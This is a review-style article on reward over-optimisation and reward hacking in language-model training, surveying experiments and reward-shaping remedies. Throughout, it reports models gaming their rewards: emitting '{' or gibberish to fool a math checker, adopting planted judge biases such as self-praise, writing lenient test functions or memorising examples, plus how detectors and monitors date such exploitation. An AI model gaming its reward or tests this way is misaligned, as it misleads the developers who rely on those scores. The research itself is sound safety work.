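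The robot's best plan is to stay on the left forever. Armstrong sees no mistake in this, although it looks disastrous for the right-hand reward. Someone who cared only about the right square, but didn't know in advance which square would be favoured, would also choose a rule of staying on the favoured square over going back and forth, because the robot earns nothing while crossing.

The result changes if each reward has mildly diminishing returns. Suppose the next turn on a square gives a reward of 1/(log n + 1) after n turns there. This reward is 0.30 after ten turns and 0.13 after a thousand. The best plan is then to keep returning to both squares, even if one reward function is much more likely than the other. Armstrong concludes that people fear over-optimisation partly because they analyse linear objectives but know that their values have diminishing returns, so that twice as much friendship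 doesn't make up for a world without fun.

This is an argument for including diminishing returns in the objective rather than for using them to detect a fault. It also assumes that the correct reward function is among the candidates and has a fair probability, which Armstrong considers the hardest part to ensure. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* disputes an earlier version of the proposal, on the grounds that allowing for uncertainty about the objective doesn't fully solve the problem.

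The danger also depends on whether the values compete. Armstrong adds a square that gives a reward of 0.7 under one reward function and 0.5 under the other. The robot then expects about 0.6 per turn there, more than on either original square, so it chooses the compromise. A commenter worried that limited resources would usually make the rewards conflict. Armstrong replied that limited resources often allow mutual gain, as they do in most of the economy.

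### What is limited in a text answer

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument applies to language models only if the qualities of an answer compete for something, most obviously length. In an answer of at most 200 words, a sentence of reassurance takes the place of a warning or an example. But many chat answers have no tight limit, so a model can add the reassurance without removing the warning. Training against a reward model often does make answers longer, as it did when Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B.

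The reader's attention is a better fit. It is limited even when the answer's length isn't, and readers are more likely to miss a warning on the third page than in the third sentence. The limit in the feed example also represents something close to this. However, developers don't normally measure how much attention an answer takes, so they couldn't tell from training records when an answer had reached the limit.

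*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) treats the number of tokens a system uses on a task as its effort. The system chooses that number, so it can also improve one quality by using more tokens instead of neglecting another quality.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, assume a fixed budget of effort instead. They prove that a system partly driven by an incomplete score gives the unscored qualities no more effort than the ideal split would, and usually less. In their model the designer's utility is linear, and the diminishing returns come from effort, as with Marshall's field. Suppose two qualities are equally important, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split of ten units is five each, for a total of 4.47. If the system gives equal weight to the designer's real priorities and to a score that counts only one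 quality, it will spend eight units on the scored quality and two on the other, for a total of 4.24.

Wang and Huang use this reasoning to explain why models become wordy or flatter their users. But they compare the result with an ideal split of the same effort, not with the model before training, which may use its effort so badly that even a lopsided split is an improvement. Their theorem therefore shows that training on an incomplete score produces lower quality than the same effort could, but not that further training will reduce quality.

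A model's capacity, meaning what it can learn with a fixed number of parameters, is also limited, though training may be far from reaching that limit. Until it does, training can improve several qualities at once. This is consistent with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where trade-offs become unavoidable only when the resource runs out.

Some qualities also help each other. Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so an unscored quality can benefit from work on a scored one. They argue that this reduces the neglect but doesn't remove it unless the qualities move together perfectly. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) calls two tasks complements in cost if effort on one lowers the marginal cost of effort on the other. For example, a model that has worked out a correct argument will find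 it easier to explain the argument clearly. Training on accuracy alone would then improve clarity too, until the model found an easier way to raise the score. Proposition 1 also excludes such complements, because it requires separable costs.

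## Rising gains from complementary qualities or from an exploited flaw

Treating a steady rise in the score as a warning sign gives a false alarm if complementary qualities make an accurate score rise faster. How much this matters depends on whether accurate scores accelerate this way in real training runs, and on whether an exploited flaw produces a different curve.

### Ten steps that must all be right

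Suppose an answer needs ten steps and is wrong if any step is wrong. If each step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy of each step | Fully correct answers | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | |
| 85% | 20% | 9 points |
| 90% | 35% | 15 points |
| 95% | 60% | 25 points |
| 100% | 100% | 40 points |

The gains grow because the steps are complements. If nine steps stay at 80%, raising the tenth by one percentage point adds 0.13 points to the share of correct answers, however good the tenth step already is. If the nine are at 95%, it adds 0.63 points. So raising all ten together brings growing gains, as raising both goods did with $x^{0.6}y^{0.6}$. Converting the results to log-odds doesn't remove the effect here, since the first three gains become 0.71, 0.78 and 1.03.

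Whether complementary steps produce rising gains depends on how quickly the steps improve. If each stretch of training halves the error rate per step, step accuracy goes from 80% to 90%, 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%. The share of ten-step problems answered correctly then rises by 24, 25, 18 and 11 percentage points, so the gains shrink from the third stretch on, even though the steps are as complementary as before.

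Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same arithmetic to ask how long a task a model can complete. If the model must succeed with probability s, the longest task it can manage has about

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. With s at 50%, a model needs a step accuracy of 50% for a one-step task, 71% for two steps, 84% for four, 92% for eight and 96% for sixteen. Step accuracy rises by 21, 13, 8 and then 4 points, while the length of the task doubles every time. The same progress has shrinking gains on one measure and growing gains on the other.

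The team also tested this on real models. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total of the numbers. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns, and the benefit of extra size didn't seem to shrink. Models made more errors when their earlier ones were in the context, so the errors were not independent and the simple formula is too optimistic for long tasks. Models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem.

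### Surges with an accurate score

Sinha and colleagues compared models of different sizes, whereas the steady-rise sign concerns a single model during training. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a study of image generators, offers a simple model of that case. A task needs n basic skills. At every training step, each missing skill has a chance p of being learned, and the model never forgets one. The chance that it has all n skills after t steps is

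$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^t\right)^n$$

The table uses a task with five skills and a 10% chance of learning each one per step.

| Training step | One given skill learned | All five learned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 12% |
| 15 | 79% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 52% |
| 25 | 93% | 69% |
| 30 | 96% | 81% |

Each skill has diminishing returns from the first step, but their combination accelerates until about step 15 and then slows down.

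Real training can be far more abrupt. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write programs for puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots. They invented the programming language for the experiment, so the model could not have seen it. At the start, the model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each, which left reinforcement learning with no success to reward. The team therefore first rewarded the share of tests each program passed. That score levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test.

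They then took a model from this warm-up phase and rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed. Then the pass rate shot up, and the model ended up able to solve the whole family of puzzles. Both signs would have misled a developer here. The flattening sign would have recommended stopping during the long plateau, before the model had learned anything useful, and the steady-rise sign would have cast doubt on the score just as the programs began to work. (This may not be a pure case of complementarity, because Sun and colleagues attribute the jump to the discovery of a key strategy.)

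The choice of training problems can also determine whether a score that reflects real ability jumps. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a small network that can already perform each basic operation and must learn to chain them, with a reward only for the correct final result. A near-random model gets almost no learning signal from long chains, but it can learn from shorter ones, which makes slightly longer chains learnable. The reward rises smoothly if the chain lengths in the training data increase gradually, but if there are large gaps between lengths, it stays flat for long periods and then jumps. The team saw the same contrast when they trained models on multiplication problems with different mixtures of lengths.

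Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing grading. In the ten-step example, if a grader gave a tenth of a mark for each correct step, the average mark would rise evenly from 0.8 to 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) replies that anyone can invent a smooth measure by ignoring the structure of the task, but such a measure is unlikely to show progress towards learning the task. For rated quality, how useful a partly correct answer is depends on the reader. Someone who needs a valid proof gains little from nine correct steps out of ten, while a student might learn a lot from them.

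All these results rely on automatic checks of correctness. No published study seems to show that combining skills produces growing gains in people's ratings. Rising gains from real improvements in quality are well established for proofs and programs, but only plausible for everyday chat answers.

### Why a flaw spreads in the same way

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the answers that a model already produces now and then. A rare kind of answer that scores well therefore spreads slowly at first, because the model seldom gives it, and faster as it becomes common. On the frontier of best attainable scores, each equal increase in 1/λ multiplies the odds of a higher-scoring kind of answer by the same factor. Suppose those odds double with each stretch of training, and the answer starts as one in a thousand outputs. After seven doublings it makes up 11% of the output, and then 20%, 34%,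 51%, 67% and 80%. If all other answers score the same as each other, the average score follows the same S-shaped curve, whether the spreading answer is a brilliant proof or a trick that exploits a flaw in the reward model.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes fine-tuning a small language model to check whether a mathematical answer matched the correct one. On an ordinary test, the fine-tuned checker accepted 62% of the correct answers, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and a smaller share of the answers it accepted were wrong. The researchers then used it, together with fixed rules, to reward a larger model during training. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply. GPT-4o's grades for samples from the same run diverged from the reward at that point and later fell steeply. The larger model had learned to exploit the checker, which would often accept a single "{" or a page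 of gibberish.

The score rose sharply in both runs, but only one of the models had learned to solve its problems. Both surges came after about 450 rounds, which is a coincidence, since the two projects used different tasks and settings.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit first. They studied 14 known tricks, including "{" and the bare words "Thought process:". Their small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost never produced any of them, so they mixed the tricks into its fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning. They then calculated each trick's exposure, which is the number of rewards it should earn per training step:

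$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \text{share of answers using the trick} \times \text{share the judge accepts}$$

The model writes 256 answers at each step, so a trick that appears in 4% of them and is accepted by the judge 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. A trick took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first trick to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. Using the judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the right trick in only six of those runs.

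In these experiments, tricks for exploiting the reward became established only in runs on hard problems. GRPO scores each answer relative to the others that the model wrote for the same question, so it reinforces a rewarded answer more strongly when most of the others fail. This reinforcement was about 2.6 times as strong on hard problems as on easy ones. A rare correct answer would get the same extra reinforcement, so flaws are easiest to exploit on the same problems where a surge in reward from real improvement is most likely.

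### Planting a bias in a judge

The clearest measurements come from an experiment that planted a flaw on purpose. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B on the marks of an AI judge that graded answers against written criteria. Another AI judge checked each answer for one particular feature and added a bonus if it found it:

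$$\text{biased score} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b$$

Here b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and the clean score runs from 0 to 1. The team trained the language model on the biased score and recorded both scores. They call this set-up CHERRL.

In each run, the judge favoured either certain words, a warm tone, self-praise in the answer, or a fixed three-part format. The experiments tested each of these four biases on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, for a total of eight settings.

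The model exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. After a certain point, the biased score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. In the other two settings, a warm tone in instruction following and a fixed format in health answers, the two scores stayed close together. The team suspects these features are so rare in those tasks that the model didn't come across them often enough.

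The team defined the onset as the first step at which the bonus had raised the average score by about 0.1 and a sizeable share of the top-scoring answers used the shortcut. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with that share set between 15% and 30%, and chose the step that came up most often. Neither threshold depends on the clean score, because the gap between the two scores is the bonus. The onset therefore marks when the shortcut becomes common, which may not be when quality peaks.

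| Task | Bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The team attributes the wide spread in onsets to the odds ratio, which measures whether the shortcut was more common in good answers or bad ones during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation had begun. They counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5, and divided the odds of finding the shortcut in a good answer by the odds of finding it in a bad one. If 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones contained it, the ratio would be 0.25 divided by 0.11, or 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the shortcut was more common in bad answers.

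Within each task, the model exploited the biases in order from highest to lowest odds ratio. The team calls this property discoverability. A shortcut that often appears in good answers gets rewarded along with them and spreads early, while one found mostly in bad answers has to overcome their low scores. This makes sense, but it rests on only six runs, and the size of the bonus also affects when exploitation begins. When certain words in health answers earned a bonus, the onset came at step 91 with the original bonus of 0.5, step 133 with 0.3 and step 70 with 1.

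### How fast the shortcut spread

The team defines exploitability as how quickly a model makes use of a bias after discovering it. In five of the six runs, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after the onset. In health answers, use of the favoured words rose from 20% at step 93 to 40% at step 103 and 60% at step 111. The first 20-point rise took ten steps and the second took eight, so growth was speeding up, as expected from the steady-rise sign.

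The exception was the fixed format. Its use reached 20% at step 171, then took 53 steps to reach 25% and another 87 to reach 30%. To find out why, the team asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature on request. It succeeded every time with certain words, 99% of the time with a warm tone and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with the format. Shortcuts that are hard to produce spread slowly, and a larger bonus barely sped up the spread of the format.

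The format run is a serious problem for the steady-rise sign. The model was exploiting a flaw, yet its use of the shortcut grew by less and less, so a developer watching for gains that fail to shrink could easily miss it. The sign can also raise a false alarm, since Sun and colleagues saw a surge in score that reflected real improvement.

The shortcuts also did different amounts of harm. On a separate test of instruction following, the model scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a planted bias. With self-praise it fell to 23.7, and with either of the other two biases it fell to 27.3. On the health benchmark, it started at 42.8 and reached 47.4 without a planted bias. It fell to 36.1 with self-praise, but ended at 44.4 with the bias toward certain words and 43.2 with the bias toward a warm tone. In those last two runs, the model improved slightly on the health benchmark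 despite exploiting the judge, but by less than half as much as it did without a planted bias.

The clean score also comes from an AI judge, Qwen3.5-27B, the same model that looked for the planted features. Two of the researchers graded answers from 24 points in the training runs against the same criteria, and their marks differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. This difference is small enough for the clean score to show the large divergences, but the judge may have biases that this experiment would not reveal.

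### Dating the onset from the training log

The team also built a detector, a language-model agent that works without the clean score. It reads the questions, the model's answers, the grading criteria and the biased score in the training log. The agent compares early answers with late ones, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often that shortcut appears at different steps, and narrows down when it became common.

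The table adds up how many steps each detector was out over the six runs.

| Detector | Total error (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| CHERRL agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
| CHERRL agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 0 |
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku | 420 | 0 |
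| Fixed monitor without the score | 217 | 3 |
| Fixed monitor with the score | 300 | 3 |

The team gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, the same log and prompted it to look for exploitation. The fixed monitors examined three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, one step at a time. Their totals cover only the three runs in which they raised an alarm.

The best detector was off by 20 steps on average. Most of its total error came from the format run, where it chose step 383 instead of 301. The shortcut emerged so gradually in that run that its onset ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on which of the team's thresholds was used. In the other five runs, the detector's error never exceeded 16 steps. Claude Code did worse with the same language model, so the search method accounts for part of the detector's success.

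Of the two fixed monitors, the one that could see the score caught no more runs than the other, and its dates were less accurate. The successful agents compared what the answers said at different stages of training.

These results don't yet show that the agent can give an early warning. It read each log after the run had finished, so it could compare answers from before the onset with hundreds of steps of exploitation afterwards. The model exploited a planted bias in all six test runs, and the team didn't report results for the two settings without exploitation, so we don't know how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also sometimes placed the onset nearly correctly but misidentified the shortcut. In one health run, the agent with Qwen3.5-397B missed the onset by one step but identified the shortcut as a formatting template, when the bias was self-praise.

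### The same training recipe, different onsets

CHERRL's main results come from one run per setting, so they don't show how much the onset would vary between repeated runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems. The reward came from tests of the code instead of a learned reward model, and the researchers left a loophole in each of two environments. In one, the model could write its own test function, however lenient, and in the other it could pass by memorising the examples in the question. They defined the onset as the first step at which the model cheated in at least half of its answers.

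The onset varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. For each of eight training recipes, the researchers took ten runs of the larger model and used the median onset of five to predict the median of the other five. The average error was 23.5%, but it was 45% for a recipe that left the problems most prone to cheating until last. A developer who sees one run go wrong at step 200 therefore can't assume the next will go wrong at the same point.

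Their simulator did better, with an average error of 11.3%. It tracks how likely the model is to solve each problem, cheat on it or fail, and how success or cheating on one problem changes those chances on others. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and needed no reinforcement learning runs of the larger one. It also helped them choose problem orderings that delayed the onset by an average of 97% compared with four standard orderings.

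A model that cheated more often at the start did not always reach the onset sooner. This is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' result that exposure predicts which flaw a model will exploit first, because the timing also depends on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem. Starting with easy problems made the onset earlier, perhaps because the hard ones were then grouped late in training, when few correct answers competed with the cheating.

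Reports of sudden shifts predate chat assistants. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained systems on simulated traffic, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and a video game, using nine deliberately flawed rewards. In four cases, the flawed reward jumped and the true one dropped sharply at a certain model size. In the traffic simulation, the reward was the average speed of the cars. Smaller models learned to merge a car smoothly onto the motorway. Larger ones stopped it permanently on the slip road, which kept the other traffic moving fast but stranded its passengers. These jumps appeared as model size increased, so they are weaker evidence about how rewards change during a single training run. Even so, Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating a visible trend would not catch every case.

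### What separates the two causes

A developer can't tell real progress from an exploited flaw by the slope of the score, so they have to examine the high-scoring answers and measure their quality another way.

Reading the answers is sometimes enough to reveal an exploited flaw. An answer of "{", for example, is obviously not a solution. Other shortcuts are harder to spot. In Deng and colleagues' runs, one program that was supposed to count the ways to colour a grid returned the right number for the three grid sizes in the examples and zero for everything else. In the CHERRL project, five of the researchers independently looked for the planted shortcuts in 120 answers, without knowing which stage of training each came from. For 84% of the answers, at least four of the five agreed on whether the shortcut was absent, emerging or dominant. However, they had been told which shortcut to look for,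 which a developer with an unknown flaw would not know.

A check for an exploited flaw can reasonably start with the answers whose scores have risen most. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that handle both images and text, and compared their reward with a separate check of correctness. In one run, the reward rose throughout while correctness fell. Cheating was more common among answers that earned more reward than the starting model's answers than it was among answers in general.

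A second measure can reveal a flaw even when nobody knows what to look for, as GPT-4o's marks did for the mathematics checker, but only if it doesn't share the flaw. After training on instructions with the self-praise bias, the CHERRL model lost a quarter of its score on the instruction-following test. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers, it scored 10.5, slightly above the 10.3 it had before training, while the model trained without a planted bias scored only 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge happened to favour the same habits. A developer using Arena-Hard as the second measure would have chosen the model that praised itself. Human raters might not have been fooled, but they cost far more.

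## Training rewards with diminishing returns built in

Developers can also build diminishing returns into the reward itself, so that raising an already high score adds little to the reward. They pass the score through a fixed function and train on the result, called a shaped reward. Three teams have tried different functions, and one also proposes using the shaped reward's curve to decide when to stop training.

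### The log-sigmoid reward

Wang and colleagues derived their function from a goal for training. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer to the same question. The trained model should then write what the starting model would write if someone kept only its good answers. By Bayes' rule, each answer's new probability is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,P(\text{good} \mid y)^{1/\lambda}$$

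With λ at 1, this is exactly the goal, and a smaller λ favours good answers more strongly. Models on the frontier have the same form, with $e^{\text{reward}/\lambda}$ in place of the last factor. The two agree if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that reward is

$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

The answer's score is $r$ and the reference answer's is $r_{\text{ref}}$. One more point adds about $1 - \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ to the shaped reward, which is the predicted chance that the answer loses to the reference. It therefore adds about 0.95 for an answer three points behind the reference, 0.5 for one level with it, and 0.05 for one three points ahead.

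With a KL penalty of weight 1 and no shaping, an answer with a 99.9% win rate has a tenfold advantage over one with a 99% win rate. The shaped reward reduces that factor to 0.999/0.99, or 1.01. The factor grows as the penalty weakens, reaching 1.6 at a weight of 0.02, about the lowest the team used with this reward for helpfulness.

If the reference answer is too weak, the reward levels off while the model's answers are still poor, and if it is too strong, the function is almost a straight line and has little effect. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each question as the reference. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that".

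They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with a range of KL penalties and had two larger models judge the answers. Both judges favoured the models trained on the shaped reward at every KL divergence. Those models also relied less on the shortcuts of formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional. One of the judges was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their flaws.

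Neither half of the method helped by itself. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every question gave worse results than the raw score, because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary and differs between questions.

### Good on every property

Developers often want answers to be both helpful and harmless, and train a reward model for each property. The usual way to combine the scores is a weighted sum, which lets a very high score for one property make up for a low score for the other. Wang and colleagues add the log-sigmoid rewards instead. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so with λ at 1, training multiplies each answer's probability by

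$$P(\text{helpful}) \times P(\text{harmless})$$

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Both answers' raw scores total 4.4 points more than the references, so training on the raw sum would not favour either. The products of these chances are 0.81 and 0.45, a ratio of 1.8, so the shaped sum favours the balanced answer.

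The two properties are complements in the product. Raising the chance of harmlessness from 50% to 60% adds nine percentage points to the product when the chance of helpfulness is 90%, but only one point when it is 10%. A reward can therefore have diminishing returns in each score and still favour answers that do well on all of them.

The product equals the chance that an answer is both helpful and harmless only if the two judgements are independent for a given question and answer. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being judged helpful and a 50% chance of being judged harmless, so the product is 25%. The true chance of both is 50% if the same people find it helpful and harmless, and zero if everyone who finds it helpful also finds it harmful. Two reward models that score the properties separately can't distinguish these cases.

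The shaped sum also did better than the raw sum in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 draws and in reinforcement learning at low KL divergence. Because over-optimisation is slight under those conditions, Wang and colleagues credit most of this improvement to the better way of combining the scores.

Capping each reward doesn't stop a model from neglecting one of them if developers just add the rewards up. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with three rewards between 0 and 1, for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. Although no individual reward was faulty, the model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn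 two points out of three.

One remedy adjusts the reward weights during training, increasing them for rewards that lag behind, fluctuate or have stopped improving. Across three mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% after training with adjusted ones. But its format score was lower with adjusted weights (70) than with fixed ones (94). This method reduces the value of a quality once the model does well on it overall, whereas a log-sigmoid reduces it for each answer separately.

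### Borrowing the Inada conditions

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took their reward-transformation function from economics. The Inada conditions require marginal utility to be positive and diminishing, to become infinite as the amount of a good approaches zero, and to fall towards zero as the amount grows without limit. In the team's example, a starving person values bread enormously, while someone with an endless supply gains nothing from another piece.

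Their shaped reward is

$$f(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r - \tau + 1)^{1-\gamma} - 1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r > \tau \\[2mm] \beta\,(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

The threshold τ is the lowest satisfactory score, γ controls how quickly gains shrink above it, and β is the penalty for each point below it. When γ is 1, the upper line becomes $\ln(r - \tau + 1)$. The team tried several settings and chose τ = 0, γ = 1 and β = 2, so a score of 3 becomes 1.39 and a score of −3 becomes −6.

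The function only partly meets the Inada conditions, because below the threshold every point is worth the same amount, however bad the answer is. The threshold is also the same for every question, an arrangement that hurt performance when Wang and colleagues tried it with the log-sigmoid.

The team shaped only the harmlessness score and added the raw helpfulness score to it. They trained Gemma 2B, a small open-weight model, on this combined reward and used a larger Gemma model to compare the trained model's answers with those of a model trained on the raw sum. Excluding ties, the larger model rated the new model's answers more harmless 75% of the time. But 55% of the comparisons were ties, and counting each as half a win lowers the figure to 61%.

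The team then removed each part of the function in turn. In these figures, too, a tie with the model trained on the raw sum counts as half a win.

| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Full function | 61% | 52% |
| Without diminishing returns (γ = 0) | 57% | 59% |
| Without the extra penalty on low scores (β = 1) | 57% | 27% |

Removing the diminishing returns changed little, and the average of the two columns rose slightly. Removing the extra penalty on low scores made helpfulness collapse because the model began to avoid answering. That version differs from the raw sum only by its diminishing returns above the threshold, so in this experiment diminishing returns alone did more harm than good. Most of the benefit came from the penalty. The published standard errors of about one percentage point are roughly what a test set of 2,000 questions would produce, so they probably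 don't include variation between training runs.

### A reward with a ceiling

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a training reward should have an upper limit, and that it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses the sigmoid itself instead of its logarithm:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\left(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{(m)}\right)$$

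The reference scores come from M answers written by the starting model. The shaped reward is therefore the reward model's predicted win rate against the starting model. One reference answer worked about as well as ten.

The next table shows the marginal value of a point of score under each function at each lead. For the Inada function, the table uses the team's chosen settings and measures the lead as the distance above the threshold.

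| Lead (points) | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Inada function | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 below, 1 above | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

PAR has diminishing returns only for answers that already score above the reference. Below the reference, the gains grow as the answer improves, so a slight improvement to a very poor answer adds almost no reward. This matters less at the start of training, when the model's answers are still much like the reference answers and most score close to them, where PAR is steepest.

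Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples. After one epoch, or pass through the data, they compared each model with the starting model on AlpacaEval, correcting for length. They also used MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of ten. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the responses on both benchmarks.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
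|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The model trained on the raw score no longer gave coherent answers. When asked to plan slides about computer chips in aerospace, it wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics".

PAR's success is harder to attribute to diminishing returns because a rescaled score without them came within four percentage points of PAR. The team rescaled the score linearly, subtracting the lowest score seen so far and dividing by the range. When training continued for a second epoch, the rescaled score's win rate fell while PAR's stayed high. This suggests that smaller rewards were enough to prevent most of the early damage, and that having rewards level off helped the improvement last. Capping the raw score and strengthening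 the KL penalty also reduced over-optimisation.

Some of the benefit also comes from more stable training. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, which is harder when rewards are large and variable. The critic's errors then distort the updates to the language model. The team trained Gemma2-9B on HH-RLHF, a public set of people's preferences between chat answers. With the raw score as the reward, that score first rose without any improvement in quality, then collapsed as the win rate fell to zero. PAR prevented this collapse, which looks like a breakdown in training because over-optimisation alone would have left the score high.

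Fu and colleagues also prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of what the critic must predict. But with their settings the limit is a million, which is so loose that their training curves are much better evidence than the theorem.

### A slow start with rapid gains later

The team also tested a reward that rises slowly at first and then quickly:

$$r_{\text{slow}} = \sigma\big(3\,(r - r_{\text{ref}} - 3)\big)$$

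This reward is close to zero when an answer scores the same as the reference answer. It rises to 0.05 when the answer scores two points higher, 0.50 at three points and 0.95 at four. The model improved slowly at first and over-optimised later.

The reward model's measured accuracy may explain this. Its predicted win rates matched DeepSeek-V3's judgements fairly well up to about 80%, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points. Beyond that, higher predictions no longer reliably meant better answers. At the 1.4-point lead, PAR already gives 80% of its maximum reward, whereas the slow-starting function gives less than 1% and so leaves nearly all of its reward for the range where the score is least reliable.

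This failure doesn't show that rewards with growing gains are always harmful, because the team changed both the curve's shape and the leads at which it was steepest. A slow start might do less harm if the reward model stayed accurate for much better answers.

### Why results for the log-sigmoid differ

The log-sigmoid beat the raw score at every KL divergence in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but in Fu and colleagues' it left the model slightly worse than the starting model on AlpacaEval. One likely reason is that Fu and colleagues used a weaker KL penalty, with a fixed weight of 0.005 in their comparison of methods. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues tried weights from about 0.02 to 0.14 with the log-sigmoid and from about 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw score. Fu and colleagues' 0.1% win rate for the raw score therefore comes from a run with a penalty about one-eighteenth as strong as the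 weakest Wang and colleagues used with that score.

The log-sigmoid did poorly with a weak penalty, but it might match or beat PAR with a well-chosen one. Neither team compared the two functions over a range of penalty weights. The log-sigmoid also did better than the starting model on MT-Bench, so how well it does depends on the benchmark.

The difference between the log-sigmoid and PAR probably has little to do with how quickly gains shrink at high scores, since an extra point is worth almost the same under both once an answer is well above the reference. Two other differences seem more important. Fu and colleagues used the 85th percentile as the reference for the log-sigmoid but ordinary answers for PAR, so PAR levelled off at lower scores. The log-sigmoid also has no lower limit, so a few terrible answers can produce very large negative rewards and make the critic's task harder.

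### Other models and an independent test

Fu and colleagues repeated their comparison of PAR with the raw score on HH-RLHF, using four starting models. Under PPO, PAR prevented the decline seen with the raw score in two Gemma models and in Llama3.1-8B. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no clear decline with either reward.

PAR helped less under GRPO. When Llama3.1-8B was trained on the raw score, that score kept rising between about 1,700 and 4,200 steps while the win rate fell from 68% to 52%. With PAR, the score also rose while the win rate fell, to about 62%. DPO, which needs no reward model during training, reached about 74%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, GRPO ended with a win rate of 84% using the raw score and 81% using PAR.

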